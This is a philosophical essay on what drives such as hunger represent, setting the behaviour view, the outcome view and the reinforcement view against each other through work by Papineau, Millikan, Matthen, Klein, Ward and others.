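# What a drive is about: the behaviour it prompts, the outcome it is designed to secure, or the effect that reinforces

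## What drives are, and three answers to what they are about

A drive is an internal state, such as hunger or thirst, that makes an animal readier to act in ways that serve a particular need. Drives help explain why an animal eats from a bowl at one time and ignores it at another. Many philosophers and psychologists hold that drives are also about something, roughly as a belief is about what the believer takes to be true. On this view, hunger is always hunger for something, and the difficulty is working out what that is.

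A hungry rat in a cage presses a lever, a pellet of food drops into a tray, and the rat eats it. Its body absorbs the nutrients and its energy recovers. When the rat is next hungry in that cage, it presses the lever more readily than before.

The three main answers pick out different parts of this sequence. On the behaviour view, hunger is about the eating it prompts. On the outcome view, it is about the result it exists to secure, such as food in the body or the energy that food restores. On the reinforcement view, it is about whichever event made the rat more likely to press again, and it takes experiments to find out whether that was tasting the pellet, swallowing it or later recovering energy. The three answers are hard to tell apart with ordinary food, because eating, nourishment and learning happen together.

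### Drives and the states they work with

Hunger is part of how the body keeps its energy supply steady. The philosopher Mohan Matthen, in *Hunger, homeostasis, and desire* (2023), compares it with the control of temperature. A cold animal shivers involuntarily. Feeding cannot work that way in an animal that moves about, because the animal has to find food, reach it and swallow it. It can also do only a few things at a time, so foraging competes with resting and hiding from predators. The body therefore regulates energy through motivation. Hormones (ghrelin for hunger and leptin for satiety, in what Matthen admits is a simplified version) act on the brain, which generates an urge to eat or to stop.

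The need in the definition of a drive is what the drive serves, but other things can set the drive off. People get hungry at their usual mealtimes, before they run short of energy. Some drugs for diabetes and psychosis also make patients hungry as a side effect, whether or not they need food. Hunger is also distinct from a stomach pang, since mild hunger usually comes without one.

To press the lever for food, a hungry rat must also register that the lever is there, and something in it must reflect the fact that pressing brings food. Philosophers use "motivational state" for any state that sets an animal to act towards something, such as hunger or a desire. Perceptions and beliefs are informational states, which fit behaviour to circumstances.

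David Papineau, in *Human Minds* (2003), sets out how the two kinds of state combine. An animal is disposed to perform some behaviour B in condition C when a drive D is active, and it has this disposition because doing B in C has led to an outcome O. Sometimes the animal's ancestors did B in C and got O, and it inherited the disposition from them. The rat acquired its disposition from its own experience, in which pressing (B) with the lever in front of it (C) while hungry (D) brought food (O). The structure is the same either way, and it does not require a sophisticated mind. Papineau credits fish with drives because they engage in feeding behaviour only when hungry.

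Papineau defines a drive by its purpose of making the animal behave in ways that tend to secure one particular result, such as food, water or sex. This definition is natural, but accepting it comes close to assuming the outcome view from the start. Describing a drive instead as a readiness for behaviours that serve a need leaves open whether the drive is about the behaviour, the need or something in between.

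### Content, fulfilment and failure

The content of a state is what it represents or is about. A belief is true or false depending on its content and on how things are. A drive or desire is fulfilled or unfulfilled, and its satisfaction condition is the state of affairs that would fulfil it.

Identifying the satisfaction condition can take some care even in everyday cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Nora, who wants tea. She might possess a cup without drinking it, drink one some day, or drink one soon, and presumably only the last would give her what she wants. The entry applies the same reasoning to an owl that wants a vole. The reasoning also applies to the rat, since holding the pellet, having eaten it, having absorbed it and having regained its energy are different states. A theory of hunger has to specify which of these hunger is about.

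Fulfilling a drive and ending it are different things, so what makes hunger go away doesn't settle what hunger is about. A drug that mimics satiety hormones can end hunger without any food, but nobody would conclude that the hunger was for the drug. Matthen imagines the reverse, an organism that is always hungry and eats constantly, much as it breathes constantly. Its hunger moves it to eat, even though eating never makes it less hungry.

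Hunger cannot be about everything it causes, because a drive can be active and go unfulfilled. Papineau, in *Is Representation Rife?*, explains why desires in general are not about whatever they cause, and the argument carries over to drives. Suppose the lever jams. Hunger now causes the rat to press harder, gnaw at the lever, search the corners of the cage and end up tired and unfed. If hunger were about whatever it causes, it would be about all of these effects as well as eating, and it would be fulfilled no matter what happened.

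Beliefs raise a similar problem. *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2004, revised 2022) gives the example of Joan, who sees a small fox and believes that there is a cat. If a belief were about whatever causes it, Joan's belief would be about cats or small foxes, so she would not be mistaken.

Each of the three answers must therefore separate what hunger is for from what merely happens when the rat is hungry. On the behaviour view, hunger cannot be about every behaviour it produces, such as gnawing, and the view must also allow for a hungry rat that never gets to eat. On the reinforcement view, hunger must be about an event that would strengthen behaviour if it occurred, since sometimes it does not occur.

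Most philosophers who work on the problem use biology to make the separation. They define a trait's function as the effect it was selected for, which explains why the trait exists. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because earlier hearts pumped blood, so the noise is not part of the function. A damaged organ keeps its function even when it cannot perform it. A function can also be one that is rarely achieved. Papineau points out in *Teleosemantics* (2016) that the function of sperm is to fertilise an egg, even though nearly all of them die without doing so. Some theorists, including Papineau and Fred Dretske, extend the notion to learning. The rat's ancestors never pressed a lever, but the rat presses one because pressing has brought it food, and on their account that history can give the pressing a function too.

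Teleosemantics is the family of theories that derive the content of a state from biological functions. In its standard form, the satisfaction condition of a motivational state is the effect that the state has the function of producing. The content of an informational state is then the condition under which the behaviour it guides will bring about that effect. Hunger still has the function of getting food when a jammed lever yields none, because hunger exists thanks to the occasions on which it got food into animals. It is harder to say which effect hunger is about, since it has a long chain of useful effects, from a full mouth to eventual offspring. Papineau picks the drive's peculiar function, which is the one effect whose absence shows that the drive, and no other part of the animal, is failing.

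Work of this kind has mostly concerned beliefs and perceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Teleological Theories of Mental Content* say that belief-like states have dominated the literature, and list only a few exceptions. In *Naturalizing the content of desire*, Peter Schulte (2019) calls desires "largely neglected" and complains that most theorists in the field assume that the standard form, which he considers deeply problematic, will turn out to be correct.

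That assumption probably explains much of the neglect. Functions are effects, and a drive has a characteristic effect, so equating its content with its function seems easy. A belief has no such effect of its own (the belief that grass is green doesn't exist to bring about anything in particular), so theorists had to work much harder to give it a content. The debate also developed around cases of error, such as Joan and the fox, and an unfulfilled drive is not obviously an error, since a rat that is hungry in an empty cage has made no mistake.

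### Two readings of "reinforcing effect"

Reinforcement is the strengthening of a behaviour by what follows it. A reinforcer is the event that does the strengthening, such as food reaching the mouth. The phrase "reinforcing effect" can mean either the strengthening or the event, and the reinforcement view is plausible on only one of these readings.

"Reinforcing effect" can mean either the event that strengthens behaviour or the strengthening itself. If hunger is about its reinforcing effect, then on the first reading it is about something like getting the pellet, and on the second it is about a change in the rat's own dispositions. The second reading has trouble with a thoroughly trained rat that already presses the lever as readily as it ever will. The next pellet strengthens nothing, so on this reading it would leave the rat's hunger unfulfilled, even though the rat has eaten it and benefited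 from it.

The main theories that tie desire to learning use the learning to identify what a desire is for, which is the event that sets the learning going. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dretske holds that desires determine which states of affairs will drive learning through reward. Timothy Schroeder goes further and holds that to desire something just is to use representations of it to drive such learning. Matthen adapts Schroeder's idea into a definition, on which a basic desire for an outcome O rewards an action that leads to O in certain circumstances, so that the subject learns to do the same thing when it is next in that state and those circumstances.

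On the reinforcement view, it is not obvious which event reinforces the behaviour. Schroeder treats hunger as arising from a standing desire to keep the body's energy in balance. Matthen takes this to imply that the return to balance is what rewards a hungry animal, and finds this hard to believe because food and sweets are themselves rewards for rats, while blood sugar recovers only after a delay. If Matthen is right, the reinforcement view is much closer to the behaviour view than to any version of the outcome view that stresses recovered energy.

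### What hunger is for, and what kind of state it is

Much of the philosophy of desire concerns what kind of state a desire is, which is a different question. The most widely held theory is that to desire something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about. Rival theories appeal to taking pleasure in the thing, to its seeming good, to having one's attention drawn to reasons for it, or to learning. Philosophers usually state these theories with a letter in place of the thing desired: to desire *p* is to be disposed to bring about *p*, or to take pleasure in its seeming that *p*. These formulas don't specify what *p* is when the desire is hunger. Someone who accepts the first theory can still wonder whether the rat is disposed to bring about its eating or its being nourished.

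Theories of desire based on learning are the easiest to confuse with an answer about content, since the reinforcement view also appeals to learning. Schroeder's theory of what desire is implies that a creature that by its nature could neither move nor feel could still have desires, as long as it could represent things and learn in the right way. The reinforcement view of content does not imply this. Someone could hold that hunger is essentially a push towards action and still look to what reinforces to find out what the push is towards.

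Philosophers also disagree about whether drives are desires. Matthen argues that hunger is simply a desire to eat. Butlin, in *Why Hunger is not a Desire* (2017), denies this and separates desires from basic drives, partly because of experiments on incentive learning. In incentive learning, animals learn how valuable an outcome is in a given state of need by experiencing it in that state. Butlin argues that these experiments show that drives and desires influence action in different ways. The Brains Blog's *Pleasure and Desire* presents desires as representations of how valuable the options are, which would make them correct or incorrect, as beliefs are, rather than fulfilled or unfulfilled. These disputes bear on what drives are about, because a state that only adjusts how an animal values things or behaves might not be about any outcome. Still, it makes sense to ask what the rat's hunger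 is for without first deciding whether to call it a desire.

### A pellet without calories

Now suppose the pellet is sweet but has no food value. The rat presses and eats but gains no energy.

On the behaviour view, the rat's hunger has been fulfilled, since the rat has done what hunger prompts it to do (unless a defender of this view insists that only eating real food counts). On the reinforcement view, the answer depends on whether the rat will press more readily next time, and experiments with sweet but non-nutritive rewards suggest that it may. If the sweet taste is the reinforcer, the rat got what its hunger was for. On the outcome view, the rat was fooled by the pellet and did not get what its hunger was for, because the need that hunger serves remains unmet.

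Even on the outcome view, though, a drive may be fulfilled while the need remains unmet. A second rat might eat a nutritious pellet but absorb nothing because its stomach is faulty, leaving its need as unmet as the first rat's. In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau holds that a desire for water has done its job once the water is in the body, even if a malfunctioning stomach then makes the water useless. By the same reasoning, the second rat's hunger was fulfilled and the fault lies with its stomach. Anyone who accepts this but still thinks the sweet pellet left the first rat's hunger unfulfilled must hold that it was unfulfilled because the rat got no food. If the outcome is instead the recovery of energy, neither rat's hunger was fulfilled.

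## The view that a drive's content is the behaviour it prompts

On the behaviour view, hunger is about eating in roughly the way that an order to eat is. A rat's hunger can have this content even if the rat knows nothing about nutrients or energy. Philosophers call this kind of content imperative, because it specifies something to do or bring about, and contrast it with indicative content, which specifies how things are.

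### Reading a state as an instruction

The case for the view starts with states much simpler than hunger. In *Is Representation Rife?*, Papineau discusses the signal in a frog's brain that sets off a strike at a passing fly. Frogs use separate channels of visual information for catching prey, avoiding obstacles and escaping threats, so the prey signal leads only to turning the head and snapping the tongue. Since a signal like this prompts only one behaviour, if any, Papineau accepts that we can read it as an instruction to perform that behaviour.

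Hunger and thirst have many different triggers, but the behaviour they lead to is much less varied. Matthen lists several physiological triggers for thirst: a fall in the fluid outside the body's cells, a rise in the concentration of dissolved substances in that fluid, a drop in blood volume, and eating, which makes animals drink to help the food down. Different sensory pathways detect these conditions, and what they have in common is that each produces an urge to drink. Hunger's triggers are just as mixed. People even get hungrier when they believe, rightly or wrongly, that their last meal was smaller than usual. It would take a long list to say what hunger carries information about, but it is easy to say what it gets people to do.

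Behaviour is also the first useful effect of a drive. Hunger's other benefits normally come through eating, and they depend on a stomach and a gut that hunger does not control. A defender of the behaviour view can therefore say that hunger is about eating and attribute the later effects to other organs.

The timing of meals offers some further support. Matthen points out that food takes a while to digest, so an animal that ate until its energy stores had recovered would eat for hours and take in far too much. Satiation therefore depends partly on a process that monitors eating rather than stored energy. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because what ends a drive need not be what the drive is about, but it does show that the body can regulate energy by tracking a behaviour.

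### Signals that report and command

Much of the current discussion of imperative content goes back to the philosopher Ruth Millikan's *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (1995). Millikan borrows an example from Elizabeth Anscombe, in which one list of groceries can serve as a shopping list or as an inventory. When the list and the bag don't match, the mistake is in the bag if the list is a shopping list, and in the list if it is an inventory. Millikan proposes that some representations work in both ways at once.

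One example is the call a hen makes when it finds food. The call exists because it brings chicks to the food, so its imperative content is something like "come here now and eat". But coming helps the chicks only if there is food there, so the call also has the indicative content that there is food here. Millikan calls such signals pushmi-pullyu representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories, and thinks bee dances and alarm calls are probably examples too.

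A pushmi-pullyu representation differs from a report joined to a command because it prompts behaviour without inference. A hen's food call sends the chick to wherever the hen has found food. If the chick instead had a separate belief that there was food over there and a separate desire to eat, it would have to combine the two by inference before it could move. Millikan concludes that pushmi-pullyu representations are more primitive than pure reports and pure commands, because an animal has no use for either of those unless it can combine them.

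Hunger doesn't fit this pattern well. A hungry rat in an unfamiliar cage may not know where food is or how to get it, and its hunger does not supply that information. Millikan regards the ability to represent goals that one does not yet know how to act on as a mark of purely imperative representation, and she counts desires as purely imperative. If hunger is too, it is a command that the animal can act on only with information from elsewhere.

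Millikan's definition also allows a state to have imperative content without being about a behaviour. A representation has imperative content when its function is to guide the systems that use it into producing its satisfaction condition, which can be any state of affairs. One of Millikan's examples of a desire is the desire that it rain tomorrow. Even the hen's call does not clearly command a behaviour. Millikan describes its function as bringing the chicks to the food and so nourishing them, which leaves room to read the command as "be nourished" rather than "come and eat".

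### Bodily sensations as commands

Several philosophers hold that bodily sensations have imperative content, a view called imperativism. They disagree over whether the command is to perform a bodily action or to bring about a state.

The plainest example of a command to act comes from the philosopher Richard Hall, who holds that the content of an itch is "Scratch!" This command names a particular bodily action.

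Colin Klein's *What the Body Commands* (2015) defends an imperative theory of pain and treats hunger and thirst as the same general kind of sensation. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Klein takes hunger to be a command to eat and thirst a command to drink, and argues that such signals have many possible causes but call for a single type of action. These are also commands to act, though the actions are broader than scratching, since someone can obey "drink" by lifting a glass or by kneeling at a stream.

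Klein's command for pain is harder to classify. David Bain, in *The Imperative View of Pain*, illustrates the theory with a sprained ankle, where the command is to stop putting weight on it. That is a bodily action, or at least the avoidance of one. In Klein's *What the Body Commands*, the command is to protect the injured part. Resting, limping and wearing a splint all count as protecting an ankle because of their effect on it, so this command is quite different from one to perform a particular behaviour.

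Manolo Martínez is an imperativist about pain, but on his account pain is about an outcome. In the schema that Martínez (2015) uses, the content of a pain is "See to it that bodily damage d does not exist". This command specifies a state to bring about, but not how to bring it about.

The reasons imperativists give for their theories are mostly reasons to prefer commands to reports. Another review of *What the Body Commands* describes two of Klein's illustrations. When two people are carrying furniture, "Drop your end!" is more useful than a piece of information, and fire alarms exist to get people out of a building rather than to inform them about fires. In *Pain vs Suffering*, a blog post about the book, Klein adds that mild hunger moves people to eat without being unpleasant, and concludes that hunger motivates through its imperative content, not by feeling bad. Martínez (2010), in *Imperative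 Content and the Painfulness of Pain*, observes that people do not acknowledge hallucinated pains. That is easier to understand if pain is a command, since commands cannot be false.

These considerations don't favour a command to eat over a command to get food into the body, since either would motivate and neither could be false. Imperativism supports the behaviour view only if the command is to perform an action, and pain suggests that this will not hold for bodily sensations in general. A kidney stone can be agonising, but there is nothing obvious for the sufferer to do with the kidney. In *Pain Experiences and Their Link to Action* (2020), Sabrina Coninx examines which types of action an imperative theory of pain could appeal to and how closely they are linked to pain. Coninx concludes that such theories cannot supply a content that meets their own criteria. Hunger is a better case for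 the behaviour view, since hungry people mostly try to eat, while people in pain do all sorts of things.

Bain's own objection to imperativism is that imperative content can neither wholly make up a pain nor account for its unpleasantness. Even if he is right, his objection concerns what makes an experience hurt. A state could still have the content "eat" without that content explaining everything about how hunger feels.

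### Hunger as a desire to eat

Matthen agrees with Klein that hunger is about eating but denies that it is a command. On Klein's strict understanding of commands, a command gives someone a reason to act only if they recognise the authority behind it. Klein accepts this and says that people do take their own bodies as an authority. Matthen thinks hunger can move someone to eat without this recognition. A hungry dog with nothing else on its mind eats what is in its bowl, without knowing that eating will restore its energy or even relieve its hunger. Hunger alone is enough to move the dog, and Matthen thinks the same is true of people. He concludes that hunger is an underived desire to eat, meaning one that doesn't come from a more general desire, such as a desire to be healthy.

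Klein separates hunger from desire partly because hunger, like other sensations, comes unbidden, and people's beliefs and desires then have to respond to it. Matthen grants that nobody reasons their way into being hungry, but points out that people reason from hunger to the conclusion that, other things being equal, they should eat. Matthen imagines being hungry at lunchtime but putting off the meal because a doctoral examination is about to start. A reflex would not give way so easily to a competing reason.

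Part of this disagreement is about the word "imperative". Matthen notes that many authors use it for any state that motivates without describing, and desires are imperatives in that looser sense. He and Klein say nearly the same thing about the content of hunger.

On Matthen's definition, a desire for an outcome O represents O in a way that moves the subject to act to bring O about. If hunger is a desire to eat, then O is eating, and the actions that bring it about are the foraging, reaching and lever-pressing that come before. So Matthen's theory treats eating as an outcome, even though it sounds like a version of the behaviour view.

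### Which behaviour does hunger command?

A hungry rat searches its cage, finds and presses a lever, then chews and swallows the pellet that drops. Hunger prompts all these behaviours, so anyone who holds that a drive is about the behaviour it prompts has to say which of them hunger is about.

A defender of the behaviour view could say that hunger is about whichever behaviour it is prompting at the time. But then the content would change from minute to minute, and a rat that pressed a jammed lever would have fulfilled its hunger without eating anything. A more careful version treats the content as a set of conditional instructions: search if there is no food about, press if there is a lever, chew if there is food in the mouth. Pressing the jammed lever would still count as fulfilling the hunger. Rats can also learn ways of getting food that no list could include in advance, and a new behaviour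 qualifies for the list because it leads to eating. The defender does better to say that hunger is about eating, and that searching and pressing are means to it.

That answer needs a principle to justify it, and a mere disposition to act does not provide one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics of the simplest action-based theory of desire object that it implies a woman with a stutter desires to stutter, because she is disposed to do so. Likewise, if hunger made a rat tremble, the theory would imply that the rat wanted to tremble.

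The usual repair is that someone who desires a thing is disposed to do whatever they believe is likely to bring it about. The woman's stuttering does not result from a belief that it will achieve anything, so she no longer counts as desiring to stutter. But this version separates the thing desired from the actions that lead to it. Applied to hunger, it makes eating the goal, much as Matthen's definition does, and does not specify what the rat does to reach that goal. Dennis Stampe also gives a counterexample. A nervous tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will cause a double fault may serve that way without wanting to double-fault.

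Other theorists say that a desire has the function of producing certain actions, whereas the tennis player's belief does not have the function of causing double faults. This also rules out trembling as what the rat's hunger is about, provided that hunger did not evolve because it made animals tremble. The account is less successful at singling out eating, since hunger presumably also exists because it made the rat's ancestors look for food, which makes searching one of its functions too.

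### When commands come too cheaply

If a state has imperative content whenever its function is to produce some effect, then a great many things have imperative content. Papineau makes this point in *Is Representation Rife?*, after allowing that the frog's signal can count as an instruction. He gives the example of a gene, which causes the cell's machinery to make a certain protein. If all goes well, the protein contributes to some feature of the organism. One could describe the gene as an instruction to make the protein, or to make a whole tissue, depending on how large a system one has in mind. But any other state with a function would also qualify, and Papineau says that calling them all representations would "empty the notion of 'representation' of its usefulness".

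Papineau holds that a gene's instruction isn't paired with anything that fits it to the circumstances. Nothing in a normal gene indicates that one way of achieving a result is better than another in the current circumstances. Some genes have different results in different environments, but Papineau replies that the chemical signals influencing those genes may represent the environment, while the genes themselves still do not.

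Hunger passes this test because it works alongside perceptions and memories that fit the rat's behaviour to its cage. A defender of the behaviour view can therefore accept Papineau's point about genes and still hold that hunger has content. But because of these same perceptions and memories, hunger prompts searching in one place and pressing in another, which makes it harder to read as an instruction to do one particular thing.

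In *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Marc Artiga argues against combining Millikan's theory of content with the claim that a signal commands whatever effect it has the function of producing. He thinks the combined view attributes commands too readily, even among states that plainly are representations. On this view, every representation passes between a producer and a consumer (a hen and her chicks, or two systems inside one animal), and its function is to help the consumer do something. It therefore has the function of producing some effect, which gives it imperative content. Some condition also explains why the consumer's response was useful in the past, which gives the representation indicative content. Artiga concludes that every representation must then be a pushmi-pullyu representation, with both kinds of content. This would rule out purely imperative states, although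 Millikan takes desires to be exactly that.

A natural reply is that only signals with a more or less automatic response are commands. A human belief can contribute to any number of actions, so it would not command any of them. Artiga answers with an imaginary case. Beavers slap the water with their tails when danger approaches, and the others take cover. Suppose instead that some hid, some ran, some went to guard the burrow and some stopped to think. The slap would still mean danger, because danger is what made all these responses worthwhile. But a theorist can identify that common condition only by first picking out the set of responses that count. The slap then has the function of producing one of those responses, and so has imperative content. This step is less secure than the rest, because "hide, run, guard the burrow or think" is barely an instruction. Artiga grants that such commands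 may be much less determinate than the hen's, but holds that the argument needs only some set of effects.

Another reply is that only basic representations are commands, whatever exactly makes them basic. Artiga responds that, on this theory, the simplest signals and human thought lie on a continuum, so its defenders must explain which difference along that continuum changes the kind of content.

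Applied to hunger, the argument would mean that hunger reports a fact as well as commanding eating, perhaps the fact that food would do the animal good now. Matthen denies that hunger reports a fact, because no single description covers all the circumstances in which the body calls for eating. But on the theory Artiga discusses, indicative content depends on what made the response useful, not on what triggers the signal. Eating might be useful for much the same reason on most occasions, however varied the triggers. Artiga leaves open whether to drop the claim about commands or revise the theory of content. Someone who keeps both can still say that hunger commands eating, but not that it is only a command.

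### One result, many behaviours

Zina Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, proposes a stricter condition, that a state has imperative content only if it can bring about an outcome through different behaviours. Ward's example is a state in a monkey's premotor cortex (a brain area involved in preparing movements) that can lead to grasping with different fingers, from different starting positions, and with adjustments for a slippery object. Saying that the state represents grasping helps to explain how the monkey gets the same result each time. Ward calls a state that reliably brings about one specific behaviour a trigger, and holds that an ordinary causal explanation of it is enough. On this view, a nerve cell that makes a muscle contract does not represent the command "contract", and a heartbeat does not instruct the blood to deliver oxygen.

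Ward also considers an alternative from the philosopher Carolyn Price. On one reading of Price, commands are involved when the same movement serves different functions on different occasions, as when someone raises an arm to greet a friend or to shield their eyes. Ward objects that a bacterium's flagellum can carry it towards food or away from danger, and that we can't tell from this whether the bacterium contains commands.

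If Ward is right, the behaviour view began from the wrong kind of case. The frog's signal looked like an instruction because of its fixed link to one behaviour, but for Ward a fixed link is a reason to deny that a state represents anything. Philosophers who follow David Lewis's work on signalling side with the original idea. They say that a signal is a command if its receiver always responds in the same way, and a report if the response depends on the situation. Ward replies that they assume the signal represents something and only then ask what kind of content it has. Even granting that assumption, their test gives the behaviour view little support, because what a hungry rat does depends on what it perceives, so hunger would be less of a command than the frog's signal.

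Ward lists biological drives among the states whose status as representations is unclear. Hunger seems to qualify as a representation under the proposal, because it can get a rat fed by making it search, press a lever or walk to a bowl. Its content would then be the result these behaviours share.

That result could still be eating. Ward allows that the same thing can be a behaviour in one context and an outcome in another, and eating is both the outcome of foraging and a way of getting nourished. Ward acknowledges that this flexibility creates a problem, because someone could insist that beating 80 times a minute and beating 90 times a minute are different behaviours, which would make the heart a representation after all. Ward suggests dividing behaviours as finely as the purposes of the explanation require, or counting two behaviours as different only if the system that uses the signal treats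 them differently, but admits that both suggestions have problems.

The content of hunger can still be "eat", as long as "eat" does not mean a fixed set of movements. In ordinary usage, a rat that chews and swallows with an empty mouth has not eaten, and neither has a rat that receives food through a tube into its stomach. On the most defensible version of the behaviour view, the hunger of both rats remains unfulfilled. Someone who thinks that hunger is about getting food into the body will agree about the first rat but disagree about the second.

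## The view that a drive's content is the outcome it is designed to secure

On the outcome view, a rat fed through a tube into its stomach gets what its hunger is for, even though it never chews or swallows. Hunger exists because it got food into the rat's ancestors, and eating mattered because it was how they took food in. They would have gained nothing from chewing and swallowing without taking in any food, but would have gained most of what eating normally provides if the food had reached them another way.

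On this view, a drive is about the result for which natural selection and learning favoured it. "Designed" is shorthand for the work of these processes and does not imply a designer.

### From purpose to content

Papineau's argument in *Human Minds* begins with an animal that performs a behaviour B in condition C when a drive D is active. One of his examples is a primate that shakes apple trees when it is hungry, to bring down the fruit. Shaking is B, the presence of an apple tree is C, hunger is D, and getting food is the outcome O. If the disposition is innate, the primate has it because its ancestors got food by shaking apple trees when they were hungry.

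Papineau argues that selection favoured hunger because it made animals do things that got them food, so its biological function is to produce behaviour that gets food. He adds the teleosemantic premise that a state's content is the condition that must hold for the state to serve its biological function. Hunger serves its function only if the animal gets food, so he concludes that hunger represents getting food.

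Papineau applies the same premise to the disposition. A disposition to shake apple trees when hungry serves its purpose only if shaking them yields food. He therefore takes the disposition to represent the causal fact that B in C will produce O. On this account, the primate has a goal and some information about how to reach it.

The same reasoning applies to the rat's learned disposition to press the lever, which represents that when the lever is in front of the rat, pressing it will produce food. The rat learned a new way of getting food, but its hunger was already for food before it saw a lever.

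If someone disconnects the lever from the food supply, the rat's disposition misrepresents the cage, because pressing no longer produces food, but the rat's hunger does not misrepresent anything. The hunger is unfulfilled, and it will be fulfilled if the rat finds food somewhere else.

A defender of the behaviour view will question the step from the drive's purpose to its content. Papineau describes the purpose as "to generate (behaviour which will lead to) the outcome O". If the words in brackets are included, the purpose is to bring about a certain kind of behaviour rather than an outcome. Someone could accept everything Papineau says about selection and still insist on including those words.

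The best answer is that the behaviours have little in common apart from the outcome. Shaking a tree, digging for roots and pressing a lever are different movements, and it is hard to specify which behaviours hunger is supposed to produce without mentioning what they lead to. This answer works well against the idea that hunger is about searching or pressing, but less well against the idea that it is about eating, because nearly every successful search for food in an animal's ancestry ended with eating.

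Papineau's examples don't settle which outcome a drive is about. When he defines a drive, he lists food, water and sex among the outcomes. Later in the same paper he describes a dog's drive as a drive to eat, and the outcome of approaching food as eating. In *Teleosemantics*, a desire for water aims at water in the body. The letter O can stand for any of these, so the schema shows at most that a drive is about some useful effect of the behaviour it prompts. Papineau needs the further notion of a peculiar function to say which effect.

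### Why the account starts with drives

Papineau's general account of content requires an end. In *Teleosemantics*, he considers a system that responds to a signal with behaviour B, where the system's purpose is to achieve some end E. The signal represents whatever condition ensures that B will achieve E. Vervet monkeys, for example, look up when they hear a particular type of alarm call. Looking up helps them to survive if there is an eagle about, so the call means that there is an eagle. It would mean this even if clouds and aeroplanes set off most of the calls.

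Survival will do as the end in this example, but it is too general for most purposes. A heart contributes to survival by pumping blood, and it still does its own job when the lungs fail to oxygenate that blood. Papineau likewise thinks that each motivational state has a specific end, such as getting water, and uses information about the world to achieve it.

Drives can supply these ends because each drive, unlike a belief, has a characteristic effect. A monkey's belief that there is water in the stream may lead it to the stream when it is thirsty, or to take another route when it wants to stay dry. The belief's effect depends on the motivational state it combines with. Papineau therefore first explains what drives are for, then derives the content of beliefs from that.

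Some animals may be too simple to have separate states of these two kinds. Camp and Shupe (2017), in *Instrumental Reasoning in Nonhuman Animals*, mention undivided representations, such as food-to-eat and predator-to-avoid, as characteristic of simpler creatures. An animal that snapped at every passing fly, hungry or not, would have a state like this. Nothing in the animal would represent getting food as opposed to food being there. A fish that feeds only when it is hungry, by contrast, has something in it that determines whether it takes or ignores the same food. Papineau holds that animals use representations of causal facts as soon as they have drives of this kind.

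### Can a disposition represent a fact?

Papineau expects some readers to object that a disposition is too unlike a sentence to represent a causal fact. A cyclist can know how to balance without representing anything about the physics of balancing. Perhaps the primate likewise knows how to get fruit without representing that shaking produces fruit. Its information would then be procedural rather than declarative.

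Papineau replies that a disposition must have some physical basis, so animals that have it differ physically from animals that don't. This does little to show that the disposition represents anything, since the knee-jerk reflex has a physical basis too. His stronger point is about what the physical basis does. When the primate is hungry and sees an apple tree, its hunger and perception combine with the disposition to make it shake the tree. A sentence-like belief that shaking apple trees produces food would combine with them in the same way. Papineau calls this process a rudimentary practical inference, and he sees no reason to deny that the disposition represents something when it plays the same role in the inference as a sentence would.

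Papineau himself describes a limit to the parallel. If the primate were also disposed to throw any handy apples at predators, it might meet a predator when there were no apples on the ground. A person in this position could put the two pieces of information together and shake a tree to get something to throw. The primate could not, because only hunger sets off its tree-shaking. It would shake trees at the sight of a predator only if its ancestors had evolved that further disposition or it had learned to do so itself.

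Papineau concludes that simple animals can make one kind of inference but not another. A critic might argue from the same example that the primate doesn't represent the fact at all, because someone who grasps a fact can use it for more than one purpose. I don't think there is an easy way to decide between these descriptions, but the outcome view doesn't depend on the answer. Even if the critic is right and the primate has no representation of how to get food, its hunger still has the function of getting food, and still works together with perceptions that fit its behaviour to the circumstances.

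### One drive, many behaviours

The outcome view explains why behaviours as different as digging, shaking and pressing belong to the same drive. Each became established in the species or the individual because it led to food.

A drive can even produce useful behaviour that has no history of success. In *The Evolution of Means-End Cognition* (2001), Papineau claimed that animals use only means to an end that they or their ancestors have used before. In *Human Minds* he considers a claim of this kind and rejects it because of Pavlovian conditioning, in which an animal learns that one stimulus follows another. A dog that has often heard a bell before its food arrives will come to approach the food's usual place when it hears the bell alone, if it is hungry. It will do this even if neither it nor its ancestors ever gained anything by approaching in response to a bell.

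Papineau explains the dog's behaviour by combining the contents of a disposition and an association. The dog already has the disposition, which represents that approaching food leads to eating. Conditioning adds the association, which represents that food follows the bell. Together they amount to the information that approaching when the bell sounds will lead to eating. The new behaviour makes sense as a way of fulfilling the drive because the drive's content stays the same throughout. The example supports the idea that hunger has a stable content across different behaviours. But the outcome here is eating, so someone who thinks that hunger is about eating can give the same explanation.

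The view also explains how a drive can fail. Millikan holds that any theory of representation must have an explanation of misrepresentation at its core. She credits the basic insight to the nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano, who thought it essential to minds that they can be directed at things that don't exist. She explains misrepresentation by the fact that things can fail to perform their functions. A drive can fail in this way without malfunctioning, because the result can also depend on the environment.

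An animal can also be lucky. Papineau describes a thirsty monkey that sets off for a stream, not knowing that it has dried up, and comes across a pool of water on the way. The monkey's false belief led it to water only by luck, but its thirst is still fulfilled. On the outcome view, this is to be expected, since thirst is for water and the monkey has found some.

### Millikan on new desires

Millikan agrees with Papineau that motivational states are about results they have the function of producing, but her notion of function extends to states with no selection history of their own. In *Naturalizing Intentionality*, Millikan (2014) defines a thing's proper functions as the effects that explain why its ancestors, or the things it was copied from, were selected. ("Proper" here means "its own".) A thing can also get a proper function from the mechanism that produced it, if that mechanism has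 the function of producing different things in different circumstances.

Millikan (2021) illustrates this second source of functions with a copying machine, whose general function is to copy whatever someone puts into it. Given a particular page, the machine has the more specific function of copying that page, which perhaps no copying machine has had before. Millikan thinks people's capacities to form concepts and desires are similar. People inherit general ways of using experience to form desires, and these take on more specific functions when they operate on a particular person's experience.

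This makes little difference to hunger, which has a long ancestry of its own, but more to acquired cravings. Suppose someone develops a craving for a newly invented food after smelling it. The schema in *Human Minds* relies on past occasions on which a behaviour got the outcome, and there have been none yet. On Millikan's account, the craving can already have the function of getting that food if it came from a mechanism whose function is to form such cravings.

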